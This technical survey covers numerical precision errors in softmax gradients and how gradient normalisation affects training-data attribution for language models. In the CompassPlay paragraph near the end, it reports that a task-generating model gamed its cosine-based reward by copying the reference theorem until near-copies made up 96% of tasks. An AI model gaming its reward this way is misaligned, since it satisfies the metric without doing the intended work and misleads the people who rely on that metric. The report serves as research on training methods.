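The bf16 threshold is low enough to affect ordinary text. About half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers had a top probability above roughly 0.998, which corresponds to a margin of 6.2. For nearly all these tokens, a loss computed entirely in bf16 would give the correct token a gradient of zero. Training code usually avoids this by computing the loss in fp32 even when the rest of the network runs in bf16, but a separate script for collecting gradients may not.

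Accuracy also declines before the threshold. Rounding can change the denominator by up to $2^{-b}$, while the true residual is about $e^{-m}$, so the relative error in the correct output's gradient can reach about $e^{m - b\ln 2}$. In fp32, this error can reach 1% at a margin of 12 and 10% at a margin of 14.3.

Barron and colleagues give an example with three outputs, the first of which is correct, and logits of 9, −9 and −9. After the shift, the logits are 0, −18 and −18. The exponential of each wrong output's shifted logit is $1.52\times10^{-8}$, and the margin is $18 - \ln 2 = 17.3$, just past the fp32 threshold.

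| Output | True gradient | Gradient from standard fp32 code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| First wrong | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Second wrong | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. The error depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong outputs. If one wrong output has all of it, the cosine is 0.71. If $n$ wrong outputs have equal shares, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 0.1 for 99 outputs. Dividing the computed gradient by its length would give this wrong direction full weight in a comparison.

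The error then spreads to earlier layers. Let $w_k$ be the weights that the last layer uses to compute the logit of output $k$. The gradient that reaches the layer below should be

$$\sum_{j\neq t} q_j\,(w_j - w_t)$$

and after collapse it is $\sum_{j \neq t} q_j w_j$. The correct expression depends only on differences between weight vectors, so anything that all the vectors have in common cancels. After collapse the common part remains. Liu and colleagues note that the output vectors of language models can have a large common component because some tokens are so much more frequent than others. Two collapsed tokens with unrelated contexts could then have similar gradients at this layer merely because both contain that component, and an attribution method would be wrong to treat the similarity as evidence of influence.

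### Correcting the formula

The correct output's gradient can be written in two ways that are equal in exact arithmetic:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Standard code uses the left side, which subtracts 1 from a number that may already have rounded to 1. Barron and colleagues use the right side. Its denominator may still round to 1, but the numerator keeps the small number, so the gradient stays accurate until underflow at a margin of about 88 in fp32. Their code sums the exponentials for every output except the correct one and passes the sum to the library function log1p, which computes $\log(1+x)$ accurately for small $x$. Automatic differentiation then sets the correct output's gradient to minus the sum of the other outputs' gradients.

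Maaz found a bug in the first published version of the fix by running it on automatically generated logits. It returned NaN, the marker for an undefined result, when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity. This happens routinely in language models, which use minus infinity to stop a token from attending to later ones. The code took the logarithm of a sum that had underflowed to zero, where the derivative is undefined. Applying log1p directly to the sum avoids the problem. Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code. They think an AI agent introduced the bug while simplifying the code for publication, and say their experiments used a version without it.

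An analyst with an existing model can also convert the logits to fp64 just before the loss. This raises the threshold to 36.7, which is larger than the margins of most models.

Another remedy subtracts the average logit gradient from every entry, so that the entries add up to zero again. In the three-output example, the resulting gradient has a third of the correct length. Its direction is correct, but only because the two wrong outputs are equally likely. With $K$ outputs, the correct output receives $1/K$ of the gradient it should have, or 0.001% for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The remedy can stabilise training, but it does not recover the true gradient for analysis.

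### When two distributions nearly agree

Barron and colleagues describe a second error, which they call Softmax Cancellation. It occurs when the target is another probability distribution instead of a single correct answer, as in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the two are almost equal, the subtraction removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error. This can happen even when the student is not confident.

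In one example, the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the student's first two logits differ from them by one ten-millionth. Standard fp32 code computes the second entry of the gradient at just over a third of its correct size and gives the third entry the wrong sign. Even when the logits are identical, the computed gradient may not be zero, because the software calculates the two sets of probabilities through different sequences of operations. The fix is to calculate the difference in probability directly from the difference in logits, before any digits are lost.

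One experiment tested whether such small errors matter by training a student for 2,000 steps from exactly the same weights as its teacher. The true gradient was zero, so the student's weights should not have changed. In bf16, the false gradient of about 0.001 moved the student away from the teacher and lowered its test accuracy. In fp32, the error was about $10^{-8}$, but the student still drifted measurably because the Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size, which amplifies small gradients. With the corrected loss, the student's weights did not change in any format.

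The proximal Bregman response has the same weakness. Its first term compares the current model with the original, and the search for the response starts with the two identical. If an analyst runs this search directly, with standard code in bf16, rounding errors could produce a false gradient larger than the real gradient from a training example with a residual of 0.0001.

### Loss spikes after memorisation

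The clearest evidence that Softmax Collapse has practical effects comes from small networks trained long after they have memorised their data. Such networks sometimes show grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the collapsed examples at each pass through the data. Test accuracy stopped rising when collapse began. This happened earlier in fp32 than in fp64, and with a small enough training set it happened before test accuracy had improved at all. They then set the correct output's gradient to zero by hand, which stopped the improvement in much the same way. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the timing alone that collapse stopped the improvement.

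"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" also explains how the margins grow so large. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss just by scaling up all its logits, and in the paper's experiments the gradients increasingly pointed in that direction. StableMax, a replacement for softmax that grows linearly instead of exponentially, avoided softmax collapse and let the networks generalise without weight decay. However, it changes the function the model computes, so it is no use for analysing a model trained with ordinary softmax.

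Long training runs of this kind also produce loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a loss that had been near zero. Liu and colleagues trace them to the class gradients no longer summing to zero. After collapse, each update pushes the weights of all the classes in a common direction, away from the average feature vector. The features then drift the opposite way, which strengthens the next push. Eventually some example's margin falls back below the threshold and its gradient reappears. By then Adam has adjusted to tiny gradients, so it takes far too large a step. In their experiments, typical updates to the last layer rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004 at a spike, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing.

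Computing only the loss in fp64 removed the spikes, as did forcing the logit gradients to sum to zero. Spikes occurred in all 20 runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, with four types of network. A fifth type, ResNet18, had none, apparently because its leftover probability shrank too quickly for the drift to build up.

Barron and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with their corrected loss. On addition modulo 31, a small transformer trained with Adam and weight decay reached these results on average:

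| Loss | Test accuracy | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% | 5.1 |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3% | 13.0 |
| Corrected, fp32 | 100% | 17.9 |

When a model was trained without weight decay on a harder task, $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97, a single spike lowered test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard loss. With the corrected loss, test accuracy rose steadily to 85%.

The final margin is 17.9 because Adam adds a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default and in these runs, to the number by which it divides each gradient. Once gradients fall well below that constant, Adam's steps shrink with them, and weight decay can balance the steps. This happens at a margin of about $\log(10^8) = 18.4$, slightly above the fp32 threshold of 16.6, so a network trained for long enough with this constant and the standard fp32 loss will reach collapse before it settles.

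The two groups differ on whether spikes are harmful. Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise in steps with the spikes on a modular division task, and suggest that the spikes may help the network find better solutions. Barron and colleagues think it depends on what else controls the size of the weights. In some networks without weight decay, a spike makes the weights larger, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate and can help, but the spikes in their own runs were only harmful.

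Either account is a problem for anyone calculating TracIn scores over saved checkpoints, because a checkpoint saved just after a spike would have large gradients on examples the network had already learned, and could dominate the sum. However, ordinary training runs rarely reach this stage, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training.

### Collapsed tokens in language models

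Individual tokens collapse in language models, even if whole batches do not. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Roughly 4,000 of the approximately 130,000 tokens in each step, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. The tokens that collapsed most often included the full stop, the comma, "to", "you" and "of", which are common everywhere. They also included "example", "org" and "last", which are predictable because of templates such as the address "example.org" and web forms that ask for a first and last name.

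Someone tracing a fact to its source probably has little interest in template tokens like these. The tokens could still clutter the results if an analyst normalises every token's gradient, because a web form repeated on thousands of pages would produce thousands of nearly identical wrong gradients.

Removing the drift had slowed the growth of the logits in the image networks, but a more accurate loss unexpectedly had the opposite effect in the language model, where the average logit after 100,000 steps was 183 with the loss in fp32 and 498 with the loss in fp64. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens already pull the features and output weights in a shared direction, and that the rounding error happens to push against it. Correcting the loss throughout training therefore produces a different model. An analyst who wants to understand an existing model needs to correct the loss only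 when collecting gradients, which leaves the model unchanged.

The share of affected tokens can be much higher when the model generated the text itself. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) reports that the residual rounded to zero for about 30–40% of tokens when Qwen3 models were trained by reinforcement learning. Many of these tokens belonged to chat formatting or programming syntax. The paper gives a threshold for fp32 and mentions a corresponding one for half precision, but doesn't specify which one the percentage refers to. The percentage is roughly what the entropy figures for Qwen3-8B would suggest for half precision, but it would be remarkably high for fp32.

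Their fix finds the most probable token at each position and recalculates only its gradient in 64-bit arithmetic, which uses little memory. It made much less difference to training than their other numerical corrections, mainly because the affected gradients were so small. Their small size would not make the errors harmless in an analysis that compares gradient directions.

### Small gradients in the rest of the network

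If the loss computes the residual correctly, the rest of the calculation does not become less accurate merely because the gradient is small. Backpropagation multiplies the residual by the network's Jacobian. Dividing the residual by 1,024 therefore divides every later value by exactly 1,024 and leaves its significant bits unchanged, provided nothing underflows. A gradient of $10^{-8}$ can have as many correct digits as a gradient of 1.

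The residual is somewhat more sensitive to errors in the logits when the model is confident. A small change $\delta$ in the margin changes the residual $1-p$ by a fraction of about $p\,\delta$. An error of 0.1 in the margin changes the residual by about 10% when $p$ is close to 1, 5% when $p$ is 0.5 and 1% when $p$ is 0.1. Errors of this size are realistic in bf16, where numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common training setup rounds the model's outputs to bf16 by default, even when later calculations use fp32. This rounding makes the size of confident gradients noisier, but only by a moderate factor.

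Larger rounding errors can occur when software adds small gradients to big ones. Suppose a running total in bf16 stands at 1 and the program adds 0.001 to it ten thousand times. The total should reach 11, but it stays at 1 because each sum rounds back to 1. Similarly, if a document has a few surprising tokens and thousands of confidently predicted ones, its gradient could lose the combined contribution of the confident tokens. Keeping the running total in fp32 prevents this.

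Small gradients can underflow, or round to zero, in formats with a narrow range. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about $6\times10^{-8}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. If the loss is an average over 4,096 tokens, the software divides each residual by 4,096, and a token's residual underflows once its margin exceeds about 9. To prevent this, software usually multiplies the loss by a large constant before backpropagation, then divides the gradient by the same constant in a wider format. The 8-bit formats have an even narrower range, and the smallest positive number in one of them is about 0.002. Software scales each block of numbers to fit the format, but when a confident token shares a block with a surprising one, the scale that fits the larger gradient can still make the smaller one round to zero.

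Attention has its own version of Softmax Collapse. In an attention layer, each token compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The gradients of those scores must add up to zero, like logit gradients. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 450-million-parameter model that trained normally for 25 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, before its gradient norm grew a thousandfold. Recomputing the attention gradients of just two layers in fp32 reduced the norm by more than a hundredfold.

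In those layers, nearly every query put almost all its weight on a single key. The true score gradients were tiny, and rounding them to bf16 left them with a small nonzero sum instead of zero. The next step multiplied that sum by the average key vector, which had become very large. An earlier fix to the forward calculation stopped the thousandfold growth, but the median error in the query gradients was still 219% of the gradient's length. Making the score gradients sum to zero again reduced that error to 0.34%.

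Concentrated attention is different from a confident prediction, and attention gradients can also be faulty for tokens to which the model assigned low probability. The failure also depended on how the model was trained. When the same model was trained with accurate gradients, its queries and keys stayed small, and the FlashAttention-3 error in the query gradients of one of these layers was about 12%, which Chen and colleagues regard as normal for bf16.

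*Lost in Backpropagation* reports that 95–99% of the norm of the logit gradient disappears at the last layer of several language model families. Unlike rounding error, this loss is a property of the exact gradient, so computing in fp64 would not recover it.

### Ill-conditioned gradients in Gemma-4

A gradient can also be unreliable because the network greatly magnifies small errors, a property called ill-conditioning. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, found a severe case in Google's Gemma-4 models. While fine-tuning them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, Lee compared the first gradient in bf16 with the same gradient in fp32.

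For prompts of 2,400–3,600 tokens that included medical scans, the two gradients agreed closely in the upper third of the 12-billion-parameter model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96. In the lowest third they were nearly orthogonal, with median similarities of 0.02 and 0.01 in the two blocks of layers that Lee measured there. Scans were not essential to the effect. With text alone, agreement in the lower layers fell as the prompt got longer:

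| Length of text prompt | Median cosine similarity in the lower layers |
|---|---|
| 200–350 tokens | about 0.7 |
| About 730 tokens | 0.48 |
| About 2,260 tokens | −0.13 |

The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 behaved similarly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model was much less affected, with similarities between 0.67 and 0.93 on the scan prompts, and Lee could not explain the difference.

The error came from the hidden states of the bf16 forward pass, which typically differed from their fp32 values by about 1%, and not from rounding during backpropagation. When Lee backpropagated through those hidden states in fp32, the result almost exactly matched the bf16 gradient.

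Lee then added random noise to every layer's output in the fp32 calculation to test how sensitive the gradient was to error. Noise of one part in a million had almost no effect, so fp32 was accurate enough to serve as a reference. With noise of one part in ten thousand, the cosine similarity with the noise-free gradient fell below 0.9 in seven of ten measurements. The bf16 errors were 30–130 times larger than this noise.

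For the image prompts, most of the sensitivity came from three middle layers, 19 to 21. The gradient typically grew about 20-fold as it passed back from the output of layer 21 to the output of layer 11, and in one case it grew 206-fold. On one prompt, a single dark patch near the edge of a scan accounted for 54% of the squared gradient reaching the lower layers. Blocking the gradient through part of those three layers made it more stable and improved fine-tuning. But the resulting gradient pointed in a very different direction from the true one, so an analyst could not use it as a more accurate estimate.

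Ill-conditioning affects the Jacobian, which multiplies large and small residuals alike, so this problem does not depend on the model being confident. Lee compared gradients by layer and prompt length, without sorting them by loss, and found that bf16 gradients can be useless in some layers for long prompts.

The evidence is also limited, because the noise test used five image prompts and all the comparisons concern the first step of fine-tuning. Text prompts of similar length tolerated noise better, with similarities of 0.91–0.99 at a noise level of one part in ten thousand. Lee did not find what caused the text prompts' errors. Other models remain to be tested.

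Even an accurately computed gradient was valid only over a very small distance in Lee's test, which matters for influence functions because they use a gradient to predict the effect of changing the parameters. Lee moved the parameters a short distance against the fp32 gradient and compared the actual fall in the loss with the predicted one. For a step of length 0.00001, the actual fall was between 0.33 and 1.18 times the prediction. For a step ten times longer, it was at most 0.18 times the prediction on three of the five prompts, and on one of those three the loss rose.

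### Storing gradients in few bits

Attribution methods often save training gradients to compare them with many queries. The gradient of one example in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so analysts have to compress it. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, lets them choose the numerical precision and whether to save one gradient per sequence or one per token. Saving per-token gradients in fp16 is risky because the gradient of a confident token may underflow. bf16 takes the same space and covers a much wider range.

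Very coarse storage can work well. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) adjust each gradient for the curvature of the loss, project it onto a smaller set of directions, and keep only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number per layer for the coordinates' average size. If the coordinates have a bell-shaped distribution, the signs preserve the vector's direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.80, whether the gradient is tiny or large. The separate number preserves its size.

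On GPT-2, this method predicted the results of retraining more accurately than the other compression methods tested, with a sixteenth of the storage. On OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage, while using less than 16 kilobytes per example. The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence because the OLMo comparison tests only whether compressed scores match an uncompressed influence estimate, which may itself be wrong.

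Confident examples could still cause a problem because Heo and colleagues store the average size in fp16. An average below about $3\times10^{-8}$ would round to zero, removing the whole layer's contribution. This will rarely happen with a whole document, but it might with a single confident token.

*QLESS* (2025), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, rounds each gradient to a few bits and then divides it by its length. Because the rounding comes first, a small gradient may be rounded to all zeros and lost if a program uses the same rounding scale for all examples. A separate scale for each example avoids this.

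No published study seems to report how gradient error varies with an example's loss, either for ordinary rounding or for compressed storage. The arithmetic suggests that the gradients of confident examples should be about as accurate as those of other examples if the residual is computed accurately and nothing underflows, but nobody appears to have confirmed this in a large model.

### Checks an analyst can run

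Four checks, in increasing order of cost, cover most of these errors:

1. Convert the logits to fp64 and calculate each token's margin directly, leaving the correct output out of the log-sum-exp. Count the tokens whose margin exceeds the threshold for the format that the loss used. A large number of losses that are exactly zero points to the same problem.
2. Add up the logit gradients for each token and divide the absolute value of the total by the sum of the entries' absolute values. The result should be close to 0, and it is 1 for a collapsed token. Maaz applies a similar test to thousands of automatically generated inputs, which also catches the NaN error.
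3. Recompute the attribution scores with the logits converted to fp64 just before the loss and everything else unchanged. If the ranking of training examples changes noticeably, rounding in the loss was affecting the results.
4. Choose a few dozen examples with a range of margins and prompt lengths, and compute their gradients entirely in fp32. Compare these with the original gradients layer by layer, using cosine similarity. Sorting the results by margin would provide the missing breakdown by loss for that model.

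The second check can miss errors, since subtracting the average from a collapsed gradient makes the entries add up to zero without making them right. The fourth check can show that the gradients differ, but not why. When they do, the analyst can repeat the fp32 calculation with noise added to the hidden states, first at one part in a million and then at one part in ten thousand. If the gradient holds steady under the smaller noise but not the larger, it is too sensitive for bf16, and the analyst should use fp32 for the affected layers or leave them out. Taking a small step along the fp32 gradient and measuring the loss again shows how far the gradient accurately predicts the change in loss.

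## Normalizing gradients before comparing them

An accurate gradient can still be too short to affect a ranking. The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query gradient's length multiplies every score equally, so the ranking of training examples depends on $\lVert g\rVert \cos(g, g_q)$, where $g$ is a training example's gradient and $g_q$ is the query's.

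Suppose two training examples have equally sensitive logits, and the model gives one a probability of 0.999 and the other, an outlier, 0.2. Their residuals are 0.001 and 0.8, so the outlier's gradient is 800 times longer. Even if the well-learned example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's, the outlier has a larger dot product with the query's gradient, and so ranks higher, as long as its cosine with that gradient is above 0.00125.

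Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, give the general condition. An unwanted example $j$ outranks a relevant example $i$, however well $i$ matches the query, if

$$\lVert g_i\rVert < \lVert g_j\rVert \cos(g_q, g_j)$$

In one image classifier, few training examples had very long gradients, but the dot product and the influence function chose only those examples as the most relevant. The same few examples therefore turn up for very different queries. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This returned only 2,279 different images, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of 0.43.

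Such a list is useful for finding wrong labels, but much less useful for understanding why the model recognised a particular dog.

### Unit normalization

The simplest remedy is to compare only the gradients' directions. This removes the factor $1-p$ and every other influence on their magnitude, including how sensitive the network is to the example and how long the text is.

Normalization makes well-learned examples visible again but doesn't show how much any of them matters. In the one-parameter model, any two gradients have a cosine of 1 or −1. The lone training example and one of ten identical copies both get a score of 1, although deleting the lone example lowers the margin by 5.25 and deleting the copy lowers it by 0.09.

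Normalizing also changes how TracIn weights its checkpoints. In the ordinary sum, a checkpoint counts for more if the model was still learning both examples at that point. If the analyst normalizes at every checkpoint, a checkpoint saved long after the model learned both examples counts as much as one saved while it was learning them, apart from differences in learning rate. Joining each example's gradients from all checkpoints into one vector and normalizing that once would preserve the difference.

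Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 similarity measures on image, text and tabular data. One test checked whether the top-ranked training example had the class that the model predicted for the query. In another, they merged the original classes into two larger ones, trained on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class. The table gives average success rates for the gradient measures most relevant to normalization:

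| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Relative influence | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

These tests check whether an explanation looks sensible, and not whether the chosen example affected the model. The near-perfect score on the first test also has a partly mechanical cause. In a classifier with no hidden layers, the cosine splits into two factors,

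$$\cos(g, g_q) = \cos(r, r_q)\,\cos(x, x_q),$$

where $r$ is the residual and $x$ the input. Dividing a residual by $1-p$ leaves −1 for the correct class and positive shares that add up to 1 for the others. It follows that two residuals with the same correct class have a cosine of at least 0.5, and two with different correct classes have a cosine of at most 0.5, however confident the model is. The label therefore does much of the work. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals alone did no better than chance on the second test, so the rest of the gradient must carry the finer information.

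Softmax Collapse destroys this pattern because it sets the −1 to zero. Suppose a model confidently recognizes two cats and a wolf. The leftover probability is on "dog" for the first cat and the wolf, and on "fox" for the second cat. Calculated exactly, the first cat's residual has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the others. After collapse, its cosine is 0 with the second cat and 1 with the wolf. These errors would hardly affect a ranking by raw dot products, because the gradients are short, but an analyst who normalizes the gradients needs to correct the loss calculation first.

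### Relative influence

Influence functions are used to find the training example that would change the query's loss most if its weight changed by a fixed amount. Barshan and colleagues arrived at normalization by instead limiting how far the model as a whole may change, then looking for the example that would most affect the query within that limit.

Changing an example's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g$. If that movement may not exceed a length $\delta$, then $\epsilon$ can be at most $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g\rVert$. The constant $\delta$ is the same for every example, so the ranking depends on

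$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g}{\lVert H^{-1} g\rVert}$$

The θ-relative influence of a training example is the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change that the example causes, multiplied by the length of the query's gradient. A positive score means the example is helpful.

The second version, ℓ-relative influence, limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which averages products of log-probability gradients over outputs drawn from the model itself:

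$$\frac{g_q^\top F^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}}$$

The quantity under the square root is the example's influence on its own loss. The limit applies to the expected squared change in loss over the training inputs, so an example that would change many predictions gets a lower score.

The training example's factor $1-p$ cancels in both formulas. Unlike plain unit normalization, both formulas keep the curvature, so directions in which the loss is flat still count for more.

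Relative influence selected images that were far more typical than those selected by influence functions. Barshan and colleagues took the five most helpful training images for each CIFAR-10 test image. Influence functions selected 4,869 different images, with a mean label probability of 0.511. Relative influence selected about 26,000, with a mean label probability of 0.928 according to the paper's text, but 0.910 and 0.920 for the two versions of relative influence in its table.

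To measure real effects, they trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, removed the most helpful training image for a test image, and retrained. The table shows averages over 100 test images:

| Method that chose the image | Change in the test image's loss | Distance the parameters moved | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
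| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes. Images chosen by relative influence had about 80% as much effect on the test image, and a tenth or less of the effect on everything else. The standard errors in the first column are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance. This is good evidence that well-predicted examples can matter to a specific query, at least in a simple model.

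The leverage correction addresses the errors that influence functions make on isolated examples by dividing their scores by $1-h$, which raises them. Relative influence doesn't correct these errors. If a logistic regression predicts two examples equally well, ℓ-relative influence divides the more isolated one's score by a larger number. Estimating the effect of deletion therefore requires the leverage correction, while relative influence is better suited to finding examples that are specific to a query.

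### Rescaling by optimizer statistics

Some parameters have large gradients on almost every example, and these can dominate a dot product even after unit normalization. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor already keep a running average $V$ of each parameter's squared gradient, and divide by its square root when they update the model. An attribution method can do the same:

$$\tilde g = \frac{g}{\sqrt{V}}$$

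Normalization divides each parameter's gradient separately. This makes the comparison reflect more closely what a training step did, and it acts as a rough curvature correction that ignores interactions between parameters.

Optimizer rescaling does nothing for confident examples by itself. $V$ is the same for every example, so a gradient that was a thousand times shorter than another with the same direction is still a thousand times shorter afterwards. The methods differ as follows when the model grows more confident about a training example and its gradient shrinks without changing direction:

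| Method | What it removes | Score if the gradient shrinks a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Nothing | A thousandth |
| Optimizer rescaling | Typical gradient size of each parameter | A thousandth |
| Averaging over tokens | A factor equal to the number of tokens | A thousandth |
| Unit normalization | Gradient length | Unchanged |
| θ-relative influence | Size of the parameter change | Unchanged |
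| ℓ-relative influence | Size of the overall change in predictions | Unchanged |

### Results in language models

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, tested optimizer rescaling and unit normalization on a benchmark for finding the sentences that state a given fact. They scored methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, scaled so that a perfect method gets 100 points. Their best version of TracIn used both steps, and they tested each step's effect by removing it and retuning the other settings.

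With pretraining checkpoints, dropping unit normalization lowered the score by 32.9 points, and dropping optimizer rescaling lowered it by 7.2. With fine-tuning checkpoints, the drops were 3.4 ± 4.9 and 3.8 ± 4.8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A second measure, the share of correct sentences found in the top ten, fell more clearly with fine-tuning checkpoints, by about 11 points when either step was dropped. Unit normalization therefore seems to have helped with both kinds of checkpoints, though how much it helped depended heavily on the checkpoints and the measure.

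The largest test came two years later. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built a method called TrackStar and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide by $\sqrt V$ from the optimizer.
2. Multiply by a random matrix $P$ that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
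3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ approximates the curvature from the compressed gradients of many examples.
4. Divide the result by its length.

The score is the dot product of two such vectors:

$$\bar G(z) = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

Apart from the query's length, this has the same form as ℓ-relative influence, with $R$ in the role of the Fisher information. Chang and colleagues tested combinations of the steps on a smaller pool of about 20 million Wikipedia sentences. They measured whether a method found sentences stating the fact, with mean reciprocal rank on a scale from 0 to 1. They also took one training step on each of the top ten sentences separately and recorded the average rise in the probability of the correct answer:

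| Steps besides compression | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Unit normalization | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Unit normalization, optimizer rescaling | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Unit normalization, curvature | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| All three | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar, with a curvature matrix adapted to the task | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Unit normalization made the biggest difference, and its effect was larger on the full training data. Optimizer rescaling without unit normalization scored 0.003 there, mostly because it returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Adding unit normalization raised the score to 0.252, and the increase in probability grew from 0.04% to 1.95%.

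The improvement in the last column is surprising because normalization penalises examples that would change the model a lot, and those might be expected to have the greatest effect on any given fact. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization mainly removes noise. When a long gradient has a slightly positive estimated cosine, that cosine may be due to chance or compression error, and without normalization the gradient's length multiplies the error. But their test measures the effect of one more training step on the finished model, so it can't show which passages the model originally learned the fact from.

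*CompassPlay* (2026) used the cosine to guide training. One model writes programming tasks for a solver to practise on, and earns a reward when a task's gradient aligns with the gradient on a set of reference problems. Over the final quarter of training, the cosine gave higher average accuracy than the dot product, with 58.3% versus 56.0% on coding and 48.1% versus 45.2% on mathematics. The dot product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200. Each reward was tested in only one training run, so the difference could partly be luck.

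The cosine showed a weakness when the same project moved to theorem proving. The task writer was shown the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient, and it learned to copy that theorem. Near-copies made up 96% of eligible tasks by iteration 75. A renamed theorem has almost the same gradient direction as the original, so it earns a high cosine even if the solver has little left to learn from it. The dot product might have discouraged copying, because the gradients of copies would shrink as the solver mastered them, but *CompassPlay* did not try it on theorems. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept copying below 0.5% in later iterations.

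### Sequences with mostly confident tokens

Unit normalization treats a whole text as one example, and so cannot undo what happened when the software added up the gradients of its tokens. Consider a text of 100 tokens. The model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.999 and one a probability of 0.2. If all the tokens are equally sensitive, their gradients have lengths proportional to 0.001 and 0.8. If the gradients are also orthogonal, their squared lengths add up:

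$$\frac{99 \times 0.001^2}{99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.00015$$

The 99 confident tokens supply about 0.015% of the total gradient's squared length. Dividing the total by its length or averaging over the 100 tokens doesn't change that share, because both scale every token's contribution equally. If a query's gradient has exactly the same direction as that of one confident token, its cosine with the whole text's gradient is only 0.00125. The text could therefore state a fact word for word and still have a cosine near zero with a query about it.

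The tokens' gradients may not be orthogonal, but even if all 99 confident gradients pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 0.099 and account for only 1.5% of the squared length.

Repetition has a similar effect when the tokens' gradients are equally long. If 25 of 100 such gradients share a direction and the rest are orthogonal to it and to each other, the cosine between the text's gradient and the shared direction is $25/\sqrt{625+75} = 0.94$. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar sometimes returned repetitive passages. When the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about a word's language, a top result was a page that repeated a notice about the languages in which an entry was available.

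Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, normalize each token's gradient before adding them up. With $g_j$ for the gradient of token $j$, the adjusted gradient of a training text is

$$\hat g = \frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}, \qquad s = \sum_j \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

and the score is its dot product with the query's gradient. In the 100-token text, every token now has a cosine of 0.1 with the total. The confident tokens' share of the squared length rises from 0.015% to 99%.

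For their main test, Liu and Yang trained models on biographies of invented people and asked for details such as a birthday or a phone number. When the model answered correctly, they checked whether the top-ranked training text was that person's biography. The table shows how often it was:

| Method | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 464 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5.6% | 0% |
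| Cosine of whole texts | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| θ-relative influence | 21.9% | 49.3% |
| Token normalization only | 94.1% | 66.9% |
| Token and text normalization | 95.6% | 70.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from normalizing the tokens. Retraining supports using a person's biography as the expected answer, since leaving it out affected correct answers about that person more than leaving out any other text did. In a second dataset, the model had to infer the answer, for example by working out a birthday from the name of a festival. Token normalization again did best, but retraining agreed with the expected biography only 13% of the time, so accuracy on that dataset is a poor measure of influence.

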